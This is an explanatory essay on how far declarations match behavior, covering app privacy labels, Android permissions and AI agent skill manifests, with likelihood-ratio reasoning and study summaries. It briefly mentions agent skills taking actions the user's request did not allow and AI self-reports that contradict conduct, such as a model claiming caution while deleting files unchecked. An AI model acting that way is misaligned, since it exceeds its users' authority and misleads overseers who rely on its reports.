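# Why self-descriptions of software and AI components are weak evidence of their behavior

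## What a self-description is and when it counts as evidence

A self-description is a statement about how a piece of software or an AI model behaves, made by its developer or by the software or model itself. App stores show such statements on product pages, programmers read them in manuals, and AI agents (models that act through tools such as a browser or a command line) use them to choose tools. Checking these statements takes much more work than reading them, so most people never check. An unchecked description can be wrong. For example, the App Store page for AirLauncher, an app for opening websites and other apps on Apple's Vision Pro headset, carried the privacy label "Data Not Collected". In *AVP-Inspect*, Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues (2026) ran the app on a headset connected through a laptop that decrypted its traffic. They found that the app sent nine items of data, including a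 device identifier, to RevenueCat, a company that handles subscriptions for app developers.

The developer need not have lied. RevenueCat supplies its code as a ready-made package, and Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues (2022), in *Goodbye Tracking?*, note that developers often have no idea how such packages handle users' data. But somebody deciding whether to install the app wants to know where the data goes, and on that point an honest mistake misleads as badly as a lie. The thing to set beside a self-description is therefore *observed behavior*: what people find a component doing when they run it, record its traffic or analyze its code. (A *component* is any piece of software, or any AI model, that others install, call or build on.)

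### Who makes the statement and who checks it

Self-descriptions make different kinds of claims, so different evidence would refute them. A permission list limits what an app may do. For example, it may allow the app to use the camera and the microphone, but nothing else that needs permission. A privacy label states a fact about an app, and API documentation states facts about the functions a program offers to other programs. A model card is a developer's account of an AI model's purpose, training and limits. It also reports test results, which can be true of the test but a poor guide to anything else. An AI model that answers "I would refuse to do that" is describing a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way in circumstances that may never have come up, and one refusal does little to confirm it.

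| Self-description | Who makes it | What it mainly claims | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission list | Developer | A limit | The operating system, where it blocks undeclared access |
| Privacy label | Developer | A fact | Usually nobody before publication |
| API documentation | Developer | A fact | Programmers who run into an error |
| Tool description (the name, input format and text that tell an agent what a tool does) | Developer | A fact | Often nobody |
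| Model card | Developer | Test results and limits | Sometimes outside evaluators |
| Self-report | The AI model | A disposition, a reason or a past action | Researchers who compare it with behavior |

The last column explains much of the difference in value. Google requires developers on its Play store to fill in a form about data collection, but tells them that its review is "not designed to verify the accuracy and completeness" of their answers. Apple's *About privacy information on the App Store* describes the equivalent label as "self-reported by the developer". Kollnig and colleagues point out that permissions protect things like the camera and the address book on an iPhone, whereas a privacy label has no effect on how an app runs. An *enforced declaration* is one that the surrounding system treats as a limit, blocking whatever the developer left out. It gives the reader some evidence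 even if the developer is careless, because the software can't go beyond what was declared.

### Under-declaration and over-declaration

Write D for the set of behaviors that a component's description declares, and A for the set of behaviors that the component actually has. Suppose a note-taking app declares that it reads files and uses the microphone, while in fact it reads files and sends out a device identifier:

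- D = {read files, use microphone}
- A = {read files, send device identifier}

*Under-declaration* is anything in A but not in D, here the device identifier, and *over-declaration* is anything in D but not in A, here the microphone. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) uses the same notation to compare the descriptions of agents' add-on packages with what the packages contain.

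The subtraction makes sense only if both sets use the same vocabulary, and in practice people disagree about the vocabulary. One developer told Xiong and colleagues that a device identifier sent to an analytics company came under "Usage Data", which the label did list, but Apple's definitions put device identifiers in a separate category. Sets also leave out quantity, so an app that sends the user's location once has the same A as an app that sends it every minute.

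Most people worry about under-declaration, because the component does something its users had no chance to refuse. How bad over-declaration is depends on what the developer declared. A developer might request microphone access out of caution, because the next version may need it, or wastefully, by copying the list from a template. In either case, an intruder who takes over the app gets the microphone too, but no user was counting on the app to listen. A backup program whose manual lists encryption but which stores plain copies also has an element of D missing from A. Here, though, the user has relied on the encryption, and the developer has made a false promise. If a study adds both kinds of over-declaration into one count of "discrepancies", the total is hard to interpret.

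### When silence is a false statement

An omission makes a self-description false only if its author has undertaken to include everything. A product page that never mentions crash reports gives no information about them. Some forms, however, require a complete answer. Google holds developers responsible for "complete and accurate declarations", and Apple's *App privacy details on the App Store* instructs them to identify all the data that they or their partners collect, with some listed exceptions. Leaving "device ID" blank on either form therefore amounts to answering no.

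The meaning of a developer's claim not to collect data depends on how the form defines collection, and Apple and Google define it differently. Apple counts data as collected only if the developer or a partner can access it for longer than it takes to answer the request. If a weather app sends the user's location to a server that returns a forecast and immediately discards the location, the developer can truthfully leave location off the Apple label. Google counts any transmission off the device as collection, with exceptions such as end-to-end encryption. The same developer must therefore enter location on Google's form, but Google omits this short-lived use from the section that users see.

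A researcher recording traffic would see the location leave the phone in both cases, but could not see what the server did next. Strictly speaking, the AirLauncher finding has the same gap. The recording shows that the app sent the data, but we can only infer that RevenueCat kept it. That inference is fair, because the company's business is keeping track of subscriptions.

### The likelihood ratio

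Statements that are often false can still be informative if they are more likely to be made when true than when false. The *likelihood ratio* measures this by dividing the probability that a statement would be made if it were true by the probability that it would be made if it were false. A ratio of 1 means the statement is worthless as evidence, because it is equally likely to be made either way. Doctors use the same ratio to judge diagnostic tests.

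In an invented example, a store holds 1,000 apps, of which 600 collect the user's location and 400 do not. Every developer must declare whether their app collects it. Developers declare "not collected" for 40% of the apps that collect location and 95% of those that don't.

| | Declares "not collected" | Declares "collected" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collects location | 240 | 360 | 600 |
| Does not collect location | 380 | 20 | 400 |
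| Total | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |

The denial has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. An app picked at random has a 40% chance of not collecting location. Developers deny collecting it on the labels of 620 apps, and the denial is true for 380 of them, so a denial raises that chance to 61%. The admission has a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.05, or 12. It raises the probability that the app does collect location from 60% to 360/380, or 95%.

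The medical guide *Likelihood ratios* gives the general rule that the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. For the denial, the odds of no collection start at 400 to 600, or 0.67. Multiplying by the ratio of 2.4 gives odds of about 1.6, or a probability of 61%. On the rough scale in *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies*, a ratio between 2 and 5 means a small increase in likelihood, and a ratio above 10 means a large increase that is often conclusive.

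So an admission can be much stronger evidence than a denial from the same developers on the same form, because few developers say they collect something they don't (5% in the example), while many deny collecting something they do (40%). These rates are the denominators of the two ratios, and they can change with how people fill in the form. If half of the 400 non-collectors ticked "collected" to be on the safe side, the admission's ratio would drop to 0.60/0.50, or 1.2, and an admission would be almost no evidence of collection. Enforcement can make a denial stronger evidence. If the phone blocked undeclared use of location so well that only 1% of collectors could get away with a denial, the denial's ratio would be 0.95/0.01, or 95.

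Published studies seldom report enough to work out a real ratio, but the counts of Kollnig and colleagues come close. Of the iPhone apps they studied, 22.2% declared that they collected no data, and 80.2% of those contained at least one tracking library (ready-made code for gathering data about users). Among apps whose developers disclosed some collection, the share was 93.1%. If all the remaining apps fall in that second group, about 45% of the apps without a tracking library declared that they collected no data, against 20% of the apps with one. That is a ratio of about 2.3, close to the invented figure. But because about 90% of all the apps had a tracking library, an app that made the declaration still had only about a 20% chance of being tracker-free, compared with about 10% for apps overall.

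The admission does worse in this data, with a ratio of about 1.5. But it covered collecting any data at all, which a developer with no tracking library can truthfully admit, so checking for a library is the wrong way to test it.

*Advancing diagnostic certainty in Alzheimer's disease* warns that a test's likelihood ratio varies with the setting and the patients, and there is no reason to expect the ratio for app developers' statements to be more constant. When several documents agree, their ratios can be multiplied together only if each document adds new information. An app may have a privacy label, a privacy policy and a machine-readable manifest, and multiplying three denials at 2.4 each would give a combined ratio of more than 13. That figure is too high if the developer does not know what a subscription package sends, because the same mistake will then appear in all three documents.

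### Reading a mismatch rate

Researchers usually publish a mismatch rate, the share of components whose description and behavior disagree. In the invented store, 240 false denials and 20 false admissions make a rate of 26%. A second invented store has 300 collectors and 700 non-collectors. If 240 collectors deny collecting and 20 non-collectors declare it, the mismatch rate is also 26%. But 80% of the collectors and 97% of the non-collectors deny collecting, so a denial is 1.2 times as likely from a non-collector as from a collector. A reader could ignore the second store's denials, but couldn't tell that from the mismatch rate alone.

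The rate also depends on which components the researchers picked. For *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023), researchers recorded the traffic of 39 apps as case studies, chosen because their labels and privacy policies disagreed. A high rate among those apps would be unsurprising and would be weak evidence about the rest of the store. Xiong and colleagues tested only free apps. The rate also depends on the denominator. Xiong and colleagues found mismatches in 188 apps, which is 58% of the 324 they tested and 76% of the 247 that sent any traffic. Wu and colleagues give 80% or 91% for agents' add-on packages, depending on how they count packages and whether they include deviations that fitted no cluster.

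Detectors make mistakes as well. Software that sorts traffic infers what each item is from its field name, and the word list that Xiong and colleagues inherited from earlier work puts "token" under passwords, though a token normally just shows that the user has logged in. Apple reproduced their findings, but four of the ten developers who had replied disputed a reported data flow or its classification. False positives make up a larger share of a detector's flags when real violations are rare. Suppose that 10% of apps have a false label, and that a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the accurate ones. Out of 1,000 apps, it flags 90 correctly and 45 wrongly, so a third of its flags are wrong.

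The most common limitation is time. A test run shows only part of A, so the under-declaration it finds is a lower bound, leaving detector errors aside. Xiong and colleagues measured the effect of interaction on 50 apps. The apps made 405 distinct network requests when left untouched and 1,276 when an automatic system clicked through their menus. The system found 151 of the 157 violations that the researchers had found by hand. Neither method covered features behind a purchase.

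A short run has the opposite effect on over-declaration, making it look more common than it is, because anything the component didn't do during the test looks like something it never does. Koch, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest*, ran popular iPhone apps for one minute each without touching them. The labels of 233 apps listed location as data linked to the user, and the researchers saw 27 of those apps send it. It is far more likely that most of the other 206 apps send location when somebody uses them, or send it in an encoded form that the researchers' plain-text search would miss, than that all 206 developers over-declared.

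### Reliability, validity and correlation

Research on AI models' statements about themselves borrows the terms *reliability* and *validity* from statistics. Reliability is how closely repeated measurements agree, and validity is how closely a measurement tracks what it is meant to measure. A model that rates its own caution at 8 out of 10 every time someone asks is giving a reliable answer, but the answer is not a valid measure of caution if the model deletes files without checking. Poor reliability also limits validity, because a rating that swings between 3 and 9 from one day to the next cannot track a steady trait very closely.

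The distinction between reliability and validity also applies to the people who check descriptions. Wu and colleagues had two annotators independently judge whether the recorded evidence supported each of 150 findings from their software. The two gave the same answer on 115 (77%), which is a measure of reliability. Where both reached a definite answer, they upheld between 88% and 98% of the findings. This is only partial evidence of validity, because the annotators were judging recorded evidence and the study did not include running the packages to see what they did.

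*Correlation* measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relation across a group, on a scale from −1 to +1. At +1 the points lie on a rising straight line, at 0 there is no straight-line relation, and at −1 the points lie on a falling straight line. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight line through the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9%. Self-descriptions can correlate highly with behavior and still be false. If every app in a store sent exactly three more kinds of data than its label listed, the correlation between labels and behavior would be perfect, but every label would be false. A buyer could use those labels to find the app that sends the fewest kinds of data, but would still be wrong about what it sends.

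## Permission declarations, with and without enforcement

Android apps and AI agents both have lists that look like permission declarations. Android blocks an app from using protected data that its developer did not declare, but leaving a tool off an agent's list does not stop the agent from using it. Developers make different mistakes under the two systems. An omission is also good evidence that an Android app does not use the protected data, but poor evidence that an agent does not use the tool.

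### How Android blocks what an app did not declare

For a weather app that needs the phone's location, the developer adds a line naming the location permission to the app's manifest, a file that every Android app contains. Android Developers, Google's documentation site, describes such lines as the permissions that an app "might request". According to its *Permissions on Android*, the system grants low-risk "normal" permissions, such as internet access, automatically when the user installs the app. Location, like contacts or the camera, needs a *runtime permission*, so the app must also ask while it is running, and the user can refuse.

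The app can't simply read the location for itself, because Android runs each app under its own user ID with few privileges. Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011), in *Android Permissions Demystified*, traced the path that a request takes:

1. The app calls a function in Android's library, which runs inside the app's own process.
2. The library passes the request to a system process, which the app does not control.
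3. The system process checks whether the app holds the permission.
4. If the app holds it, the system process carries out the request. If not, the app gets a security error.

If an app's manifest omits the location line, the app never holds the permission, so the check fails whatever the app's code does. The library sometimes makes the same check, but an app can bypass it by contacting the system process directly, so only the system's own check is reliable. For a few permissions, including internet access, the kernel (the core of the operating system) makes the check.

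Under-declaration should therefore be impossible for anything that a permission protects. Nothing in the process prevents over-declaration.

### Caps and predictions

An enforced permission list limits what an app can do but doesn't show what it will do. For example, a chat app may hold the microphone permission for years and never use it because the phone's owner only types.

The list also omits the reason for the access and the destination of the data. A weather app and an app built to track people's movements could have identical lists, both including location and internet access. *50 Ways to Leak Your Data* (Reardon, Feal and colleagues, 2019) points out that permissions indicate only what data an app might access, and that researchers have to inspect its network traffic to learn who receives the data. Any advertising or analytics package inside the app gets the same access as the app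 itself, so a user who lets a map show their position may also be letting an advertising company read it.

Liao and Xing (2026), in *Many a Little Makes a Mickle*, examined the code of 9,875 popular Android apps and found 846 in which sensitive data could flow to the network. In one example, the social app Chatous sends a lasting device identifier in the same message as the user's preferences and language setting. Liao and Xing accept that the app may need the language setting, but think a temporary identifier would have been enough. Android's permission system doesn't restrict this, because it controls access to data but not what the developer does with it afterwards.

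A permission can also allow more than its name suggests. Apps scan for Bluetooth devices and Wi-Fi access points to connect to them, but *Your Signal, Their Data* (2025) describes how the same scans can substitute for location data and let companies track users.

Developers can raise the cap later, too. Android sorts related permissions into groups, and once a user has granted one permission in a group, the system grants others in that group without asking again. An app that could read text messages to pick up login codes might gain the ability to send text messages in its next update. Akanji, Egele and Stringhini (2026), in *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk*, compared successive versions of 2,244,575 apps from a research archive. In 381,026 of them (17%), a later version added a permission to a group that the app already used. The count comes from manifests, so it includes apps whose users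 may never have granted the first permission. But the researchers also updated test apps on phones running Android 16, and the new permissions took effect with no prompt. The manifest remains a true cap because the developer still has to declare the addition, but the user's knowledge of it goes out of date.

### How many apps ask for more than they need

Felt and colleagues made the first large measurement of over-declaration on Android in 2011. They wanted to compare the permissions an app requested with those its code needed, but Android's documentation gave the requirements for only 78 functions, so they worked out the rest by experiment. They modified Android 2.2 to log every permission check, generated tests that called the system's functions automatically, and then ran the tests with and without each permission to confirm the results. They covered 85% of the functions and found 1,259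 that check a permission. The documentation also appeared to be wrong about 6 of its 78 functions.

With this map, the researchers built a program called Stowaway. It lists the system functions that appear in an app's compiled code, looks up the permissions they need, and flags any permission in the manifest that they don't need. The sample came from Google's Android store in October 2010. It included 100 popular paid apps and 100 recent additions, and the rest were the most popular free apps. The researchers set aside 24 apps for development, checked 40 of the remaining 940 by hand, and ran Stowaway on the other 900. It flagged permissions in 323 of them, or 35.8%.

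Some of those flags were wrong. Apps can choose which function to call by name at runtime, and Stowaway could not always determine the choice. It flagged 32.7% of the 795 apps where it could. The researchers checked 40 apps by hand and found that 3 of the 42 permissions Stowaway had flagged in them were necessary, a false positive rate of 7%. Applying that rate lowers the share of over-declaring apps to about 30%. Stowaway also missed some over-declaration, because it counted a permission as needed even if the code that used it could never run.

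Most of the over-declaring apps were off by little. Of those among the 795, 56% had a single unnecessary permission and 94% had four or fewer, which looks more like error than a grab for data. Felt and colleagues could often identify the error:

- **Similar names.** Two permissions, for reading the state of the network and the state of the Wi-Fi connection, sound alike. Of the apps that requested the Wi-Fi one unnecessarily, 71% really did need the network one.
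- **Work done by another app.** An app that opens the phone's own camera app to take a picture does not need the camera permission. Of the apps that requested it unnecessarily, 81% did exactly this.
- **Bad advice.** One developer had requested a permission that a highly ranked page in Google's search results wrongly described as necessary.
- **Leftovers.** Some apps still declared permissions that Google had withdrawn in 2008, or that developers normally use only for testing.

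Developers also had a reason to request in advance any permissions they expected to need later, because at the time an app would not update automatically if the new version requested more permissions.

In a recent study, Liao and Xing found that 1,952 of 9,875 apps (19.8%) declared permissions that their code did not use. They checked 30 of the flagged apps by hand and confirmed the finding for 23, which would put the true share nearer 15%. The studies are too different to show that developers have become twice as careful since 2011. Liao and Xing looked only at apps with at least 10 million downloads, and their analysis failed on 31% of those, mostly because large apps took too long. They also relied on older maps of which functions need which permissions, and these maps omit some newer functions.

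Liao and Xing found 248 apps that still declared a permission Google had deprecated in Android 5.0. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026) attributes such cases partly to development tools that do not require developers to remove old permissions.

### Apps that got around the cap

Over-declaration makes a permission list a weaker prediction of what an app will do, but the list still limits what the app can access. Reardon and colleagues tested that limit by running 88,113 apps from Google's store on phones with a modified version of Android. A program tapped and swiped at random for ten minutes per app version. They recorded the network traffic, decrypted it where they could, and searched it for location data and device identifiers that the app had no permission to read.

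In some of the cases the researchers found, the same data was available by another route that Android had failed to guard. In others, an app that held the permission had left the data where an app without it could read it. Google paid the researchers a reward for reporting the flaws. Felt and colleagues had already noticed that such gaps were likely because Android had no central policy for permission checks, so protection depended on programmers adding a check everywhere one was needed.

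The researchers caught only a few dozen apps doing this, fewer than one in a thousand of those they ran, though any count from test runs is a lower bound. When they searched the whole collection for the code responsible, they found it in more than 12,000 apps, nearly all of it from a single widely used software package. That number overstates how many apps do this, since some may have held the permission and others may never run the code. So for most apps, a missing permission is still strong evidence that the app does not get the data, but the evidence is weaker when a company badly wants the data and has the skill to look for a way around the permission.

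Newer studies have found other gaps. *Your Signal, Their Data* reports two packages that obtained Wi-Fi data without the required permission on older versions of Android. Akanji and colleagues studied permissions that developers define themselves to control which other apps may use their app's data. Unless the developer chooses a stricter setting, Android gives such a permission to any app that declares it, with no prompt. They found 307 pairs of apps from different developers in which this exposed one app's sensitive data, such as contacts, text messages or medical records, to the other, and they used test apps on Android 16 to confirm that the data could be read. That is a small number for an archive of nearly six million apps, though the method would have missed pairs with disguised code. In these cases, an app can read a user's contacts even though its manifest doesn't list the contacts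 permission.

### A permission list that restricts nothing

Add-on packages for AI agents, called *skills*, are folders containing a file of written instructions and often scripts. The agent follows the instructions and runs the scripts with whatever access it already has. The header of the instruction file can include a field named "allowed-tools". Agent Skills, the specification for the format, defines this field as a list of tools that are "pre-approved to run", though a reader might take it for a list of the only tools the skill may use. An agent normally asks the user before actions such as running a command. In at least one major agent, listing a tool in the field lets the agent use it without asking, and every unlisted tool stays available.

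In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared this field with the contents of skills from two marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub. They collected 6,309 listings, excluding the most popular skills and those that were rarely used. An AI model read every file in each skill and labeled what the skill could do. Half the listings showed evidence that the skill could run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), and 31% showed evidence that it could send data over the network.

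Of the 6,061 listings with a readable header, only 770 (13%) declared any tools. The researchers compared those declarations with the model's labels for five kinds of capability, including shell commands, network access and reading files:

| Declaration compared with the skill's contents | Listings | Share of the 770 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out something the skill can do | 300 | 39% |
| Lists something the skill does not need | 147 | 19% |
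| Both | 157 | 20% |
| Matches | 166 | 22% |

Adding the listings with both errors to each side, 59% under-declared and 39% over-declared.

These figures are only as accurate as the labels, which are hard to check. Three of the five authors work for Metano Labs, which built and operates the scanner, and no outside party has evaluated the scanner. The company has not released the scan reports or the instructions it gave the model. When the researchers rescanned 89 skills, only 84% got the same verdict on whether they were malicious.

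Pandey and colleagues also ran nearly all the skills in an isolated test environment. They saw 91 of the 770 declaring skills use at least one of the five capabilities, and 54 of those used one that the author had not declared. This is consistent with the labels, but most skills ran only once, without a comparison run to separate the skill's activity from the agent's own. The reading and the test run together flagged 3,339 listings as risky, but only 978 of these (29%) were flagged by both. Those flags concern risk in general, not the accuracy of declarations, but they show how much a study's findings about a skill depend on the method. Some disagreement is unavoidable with such short runs. According to the reading, half the listings could run shell commands, while the researchers saw about one in twelve do so.

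### Why the common error changes direction

Android apps are known for declaring too many permissions, whereas these skills tend to declare too few. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement. If an Android developer forgets to declare a permission, the feature that needs it fails in testing, so developers add most missing permissions before publishing the app. They may also add one or two unnecessary permissions in the hope of fixing the error. These cause no failure, so they can stay in the manifest for years.

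Skill authors get no such correction. If they forget to list the shell, the skill still works, and at worst the user has to approve a command.

These counts do show a reversal, but Stowaway checked only for unnecessary permissions, so it could not have found that under-declaration was the bigger problem. Over-declaration also remained common without enforcement, affecting 39% of the skills that declared permissions, compared with roughly a third of the apps in 2011. The methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but removing enforcement seems to add under-declaration without reducing over-declaration much.

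"Under-declaration" is also milder here than the term suggests, because the specification does not require authors to list everything that a skill can do. An author might leave out the shell on purpose so that the agent asks the user about each command, and the study counts this cautious choice as an error. Over-declaring is riskier for the user, as Pandey and colleagues recognize, because it lets the agent use unneeded tools without asking. Android, by contrast, still asks the user about an unnecessary runtime permission, and the user can refuse it.

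### What the format cannot express

About 13% of the listings showed evidence of access to credentials, such as passwords and the keys that programs use to log in to online services. A user would want to know this before installing a skill, but an author cannot declare it in the allowed-tools field, which lists tools rather than the data they can access. An agent can open a file of login keys with the same file-reading tool that it uses for meeting notes. Android can have a permission for contacts because it checks access to them separately, whereas a skill can use anything that the agent's session can already reach.

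The format does have an optional "compatibility" field, where an author can write a sentence about what the skill requires. Software can't reliably compare free text with a skill's contents, so Pandey and colleagues left credentials out of their comparison, along with environment variables (settings that programs read from the system, which often include login keys). Including them would have made every listing look under-declared because the format has no dedicated fields for them. In August 2026, four proposals to add such fields or similar ones were open in the format's public repository. A new field would let honest authors disclose access to credentials, but it would not limit that access unless agents enforced it.

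Even a complete and enforced list of tools would not show whether a skill should use them at a given moment. In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged skills against particular user requests and found that 6,590 of 68,312 skills took actions the request did not call for or allow.

### Declaring more often and less accurately

Listings with a readable header declared tools more often on the ClawHub marketplace (17.7%) than on the skillsmp marketplace (9.9%). But 88% of the declarations on ClawHub left something out, compared with 31% on skillsmp. This suggests that declaring tools is not a sign of a careful author.

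Pandey and colleagues do not establish the cause, but their figures suggest two possibilities. Skills on ClawHub seem to do more, which would give their authors more to leave out. The study rated 65.6% of ClawHub listings as carrying some risk, against 39.0% on skillsmp. Publishers on skillsmp may also reuse headers more often, since they averaged 4.1 listings each in the sample, against 1.7 on ClawHub. A publisher who copies one accurate header into dozens of skills would improve the marketplace's rate without any other author being more careful. Comparing skills with similar capabilities would test the first explanation, and counting each publisher once would test the second.

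The gap also affects how to read the overall figure of 59%. The published percentages imply that 340 of the 457 under-declaring listings were on ClawHub and 117 on skillsmp. Only 48 of ClawHub's declaring listings did not under-declare, so at least 99 of the 147 listings that only over-declared were on skillsmp. Some of the listings with both errors were probably there too, and if at least 19 were, over-declaration was the more common error on skillsmp. The reversal Pandey and colleagues report for skills in general may therefore hold on only one of the two marketplaces.

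## Privacy labels in the app stores

A privacy label has no effect on what an app can do, so in that respect it is more like the allowed-tools field of agent skills than Android's permission list. But Apple and Google both require a complete answer, so researchers can count an omission as an error. Some have recorded what apps send and compared it with the label. Others have compared the label with the app's privacy policy, which is easier to do for thousands of apps but can only show that a developer has given two different accounts.

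### How developers fill in the forms

Apple has required a privacy label for every new or updated app since December 2020. If the developer declares that the app collects no data, the label reads "Data Not Collected". Otherwise, according to Koch and colleagues, the developer picks data types from a list, such as email address or precise location, and gives the purposes of each, such as analytics or third-party advertising. The developer must also say whether the app links the data to the user's identity and whether anyone uses it for tracking, which means combining it with other companies' data for advertising or passing it to a data broker.

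Google introduced its Data Safety form in 2022. According to *Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun, Noureddine and colleagues, 2026), the form covers 38 types of data in 14 categories, and developers declare separately what an app collects and what it shares with third parties. Data sent to a "service provider", a company that processes it only on the developer's behalf, does not count as shared. An app can therefore send data to an outside analytics company and still display "No data shared with third parties". The exemption ends if the analytics company combines data from many apps to build advertising profiles, but the developer may not know the company is doing this.

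On both forms, developers' answers must cover any third-party packages in their apps. Apple does not count data as collected if the recipient discards it immediately, while Google generally does.

### What the stores verify

Both stores leave accuracy to the developer, as noted earlier. Khatun and colleagues add that nobody systematically compares Google's labels with privacy policies either.

The forms accept answers that seem to contradict each other. In November 2021, Koch and colleagues found 713 apps whose developers said they collected a device ID without linking it to the user, and 91 whose developers said the same of phone numbers. The researchers consider this impossible, because such data identifies the user. Khatun and colleagues looked at 3,111 Google Play apps with no link to a privacy policy. The developers of 24% of these apps declared that they shared data but collected none,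 although data normally has to leave the phone before anyone can share it.

The stores have also been slow to make developers supply labels. Apple didn't require one until developers next updated their apps, and nearly a year after the launch, 49% of the apps that Koch and colleagues could find in the German store had none. Google requires even developers who collect no data to complete its form, but *KeyDroid* (2025) found that many Google Play apps still lacked labels, though more had them than in 2023.

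Koch and colleagues saw no sign that developers faced consequences for violating their privacy labels. Apple does at least sometimes examine outside evidence, since it reproduced the Vision Pro study's findings.

### What untouched iPhone apps send

To test app traffic, Koch and colleagues downloaded the top 100 apps in each of 22 categories, which came to 1,687 apps after removing duplicates. They prepared an iPhone with 18 known values to search for in the traffic. Some were decoys, such as an invented contact, calendar entry and text message, and others were facts about the phone, such as its serial number. A program installed each app, granted it most permissions, opened it and left it alone for one minute while a computer decrypted and recorded the traffic.

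The researchers found only five of the 18 values: the phone's name, its local network address, its location, the Wi-Fi network's name and the operating system version. They found no app sending the decoy contacts or messages in readable form. Still, at least 276 apps, about 27% of those with labels, sent something that their labels did not list. Another 641 apps had no label.

Most of the 276 apps are counted because they sent the operating system version. In the study, 209 apps sent it although their developers had not declared any diagnostic data. Koch and colleagues expected developers to declare it, but accept that it is arguably not personal data. Developers also have an ordinary reason to want it, since they need to know which devices they must support.

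At least 276 apps send undeclared data, and the true number may be higher because the test was short and the search would have missed encoded values. Some of these apps' labels could still be accurate if the servers did not keep the data, which the recordings cannot show.

### How much "Data Not Collected" is worth

The advertising identifier makes a better test than the operating system version. Apple provides this number so that advertisers can recognize the same phone in different companies' apps, and developers who only want to recognize a phone in their own apps have a separate identifier for that. Nobody had given the apps permission to track, so the test phone supplied a row of zeros in place of the real number. Of the apps with labels, 203 sent the zeros anyway:

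| What the developer declared | Apps | Sent the identifier | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Not Collected | 168 | 8 | 5% |
| Other data, but not identifiers for tracking | 486 | 62 | 13% |
| Identifiers for tracking | 368 | 133 | 36% |
| Total | 1,022 | 203 | 20% |

The label "Data Not Collected" appeared on 160 of the 819 apps that did not send the identifier (19.5%) and on 8 of the 203 that did (3.9%), a likelihood ratio of about 5. The label raises the probability that an app does not send the identifier at launch from 80% to 95%. Because only eight apps had the label and sent the identifier, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5 to 10.

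That is better than the ratio of 2.3 from Kollnig and colleagues' counts of tracking libraries, perhaps because an app can contain a library without using it in the first minute. Developers who declared other data but left out tracking identifiers were also denying that they collected them, but their denial is weaker evidence, with a ratio of only 1.7. This may be because developers who declare nothing tend to make simple apps without advertising.

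The ratio of 5 holds only for the advertising identifier. Of the same 168 apps labeled "Data Not Collected", 92 (55%) sent the operating system version. If the recipients kept that data, the label, taken literally, was false for those 92 apps.

### Testing the stated purposes

*Lalaine* (2022) describes a larger test that also checked why apps sent data. The researchers collected 366,685 iPhone apps and selected those whose code calls system functions that return types of data on Apple's list, and those whose labels disagreed with their privacy policies. They sampled 6,332 of these and ran each for three minutes while a program pressed buttons and filled in fields. 5,102 apps completed the test, and the rest crashed.

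The software compared the values the phone gave each app with the values the app sent out. It also searched the traffic for 197 keywords to catch data users had typed in. A trained classifier then inferred the purpose of each transmission from clues such as which company received it. The researchers checked 1,000 of these inferences by hand, and 94% were right.

The study sorts mismatches into three types. Suppose that a game sends a device ID for both analytics and third-party advertising:

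| Type | What the game's label might state | Apps with this type |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect | Nothing about a device ID | 3,281 |
| Contrary | Device ID, for app functionality | 1,628 |
| Inadequate | Device ID, for analytics only | 677 |

3,423 apps (67%) had at least one mismatch. The counts in the table add up to more than that because the same app's label can leave out one item and give the wrong purpose for another.

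The 67% figure is probably too high for the App Store as a whole. The sample excluded apps whose code called none of the listed functions and whose labels matched their policies, which are the apps most likely to have accurate labels. For the kind of app in the sample, the figure may be too low. Four students explored 81 apps by hand and found mismatches in 64, while the software flagged 49. The researchers estimate that the software finds 61% of mismatches and that 89% of those it reports are real.

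As in Koch and colleagues' test, developers most often left out diagnostic data, such as screen size or operating system version. *Lalaine* points out that a company can combine enough of these details to recognize a particular phone. Developers also often omitted user IDs, device IDs and location.

Newer traffic studies have found high rates too, including the 58% in the Vision Pro study. For Google's form, Arkalakis and colleagues ran nearly 5,000 Android apps and found that 81% misrepresented their data practices, as cited in *PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2026). These figures don't show that labels are getting worse, because the studies chose and ran apps differently. According to *Investigating Data Flows from Android Games* (2026), Android traffic has become harder to decrypt since 2018. This may be one reason so much work on Google's form compares it with documents.

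### Comparing labels with privacy policies

Researchers who compare documents use language models to read the privacy policies and turn them into lists of data types that they can set beside the labels. *Honesty is the Best Policy* did this for 474,669 iPhone apps. Khatun and colleagues covered 6,051 apps on Google Play, and Silva and colleagues covered 7,770 Google Play games and 1,711 other apps. They report very different rates, partly because they counted different things:

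| Study | What it counted | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Honesty is the Best Policy* | iPhone apps labeled "Data Not Collected" | 97% |
| Khatun and colleagues | Data categories, for collection | 33% |
| Khatun and colleagues | Data categories, for sharing | 31% |
| Silva and colleagues | Game policies, each paired with its most downloaded game | 53% |
| Silva and colleagues | Policies of other apps, paired the same way | 61% |

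The 97% figure is the hardest to interpret. The researchers kept only apps whose policies contained a passage about data collection, which removed many apps whose developers had nothing to say about it. The figure also seems to count every remaining "Data Not Collected" app except the 4,359 whose policies contained a matching denial. A narrower count is more informative. The policies of 131,310 of these 172,924 apps (76%) had a passage about collecting data that identifies the user.

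Khatun and colleagues also report that over 90% of apps had at least one disagreement between label and policy about collection. But the software compared 14 categories for each app. If it misread 5% of categories at random, about half of all apps would show a disagreement even if every label matched its policy. The rate per category is harder to explain by such errors, because it was about a third, or between four and five disagreements for the average app.

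The two-thirds agreement between label and policy overstates how consistent they are, because both documents leave most categories blank. Khatun and colleagues corrected for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sources agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was about 0.31 for collection and 0.16 for sharing.

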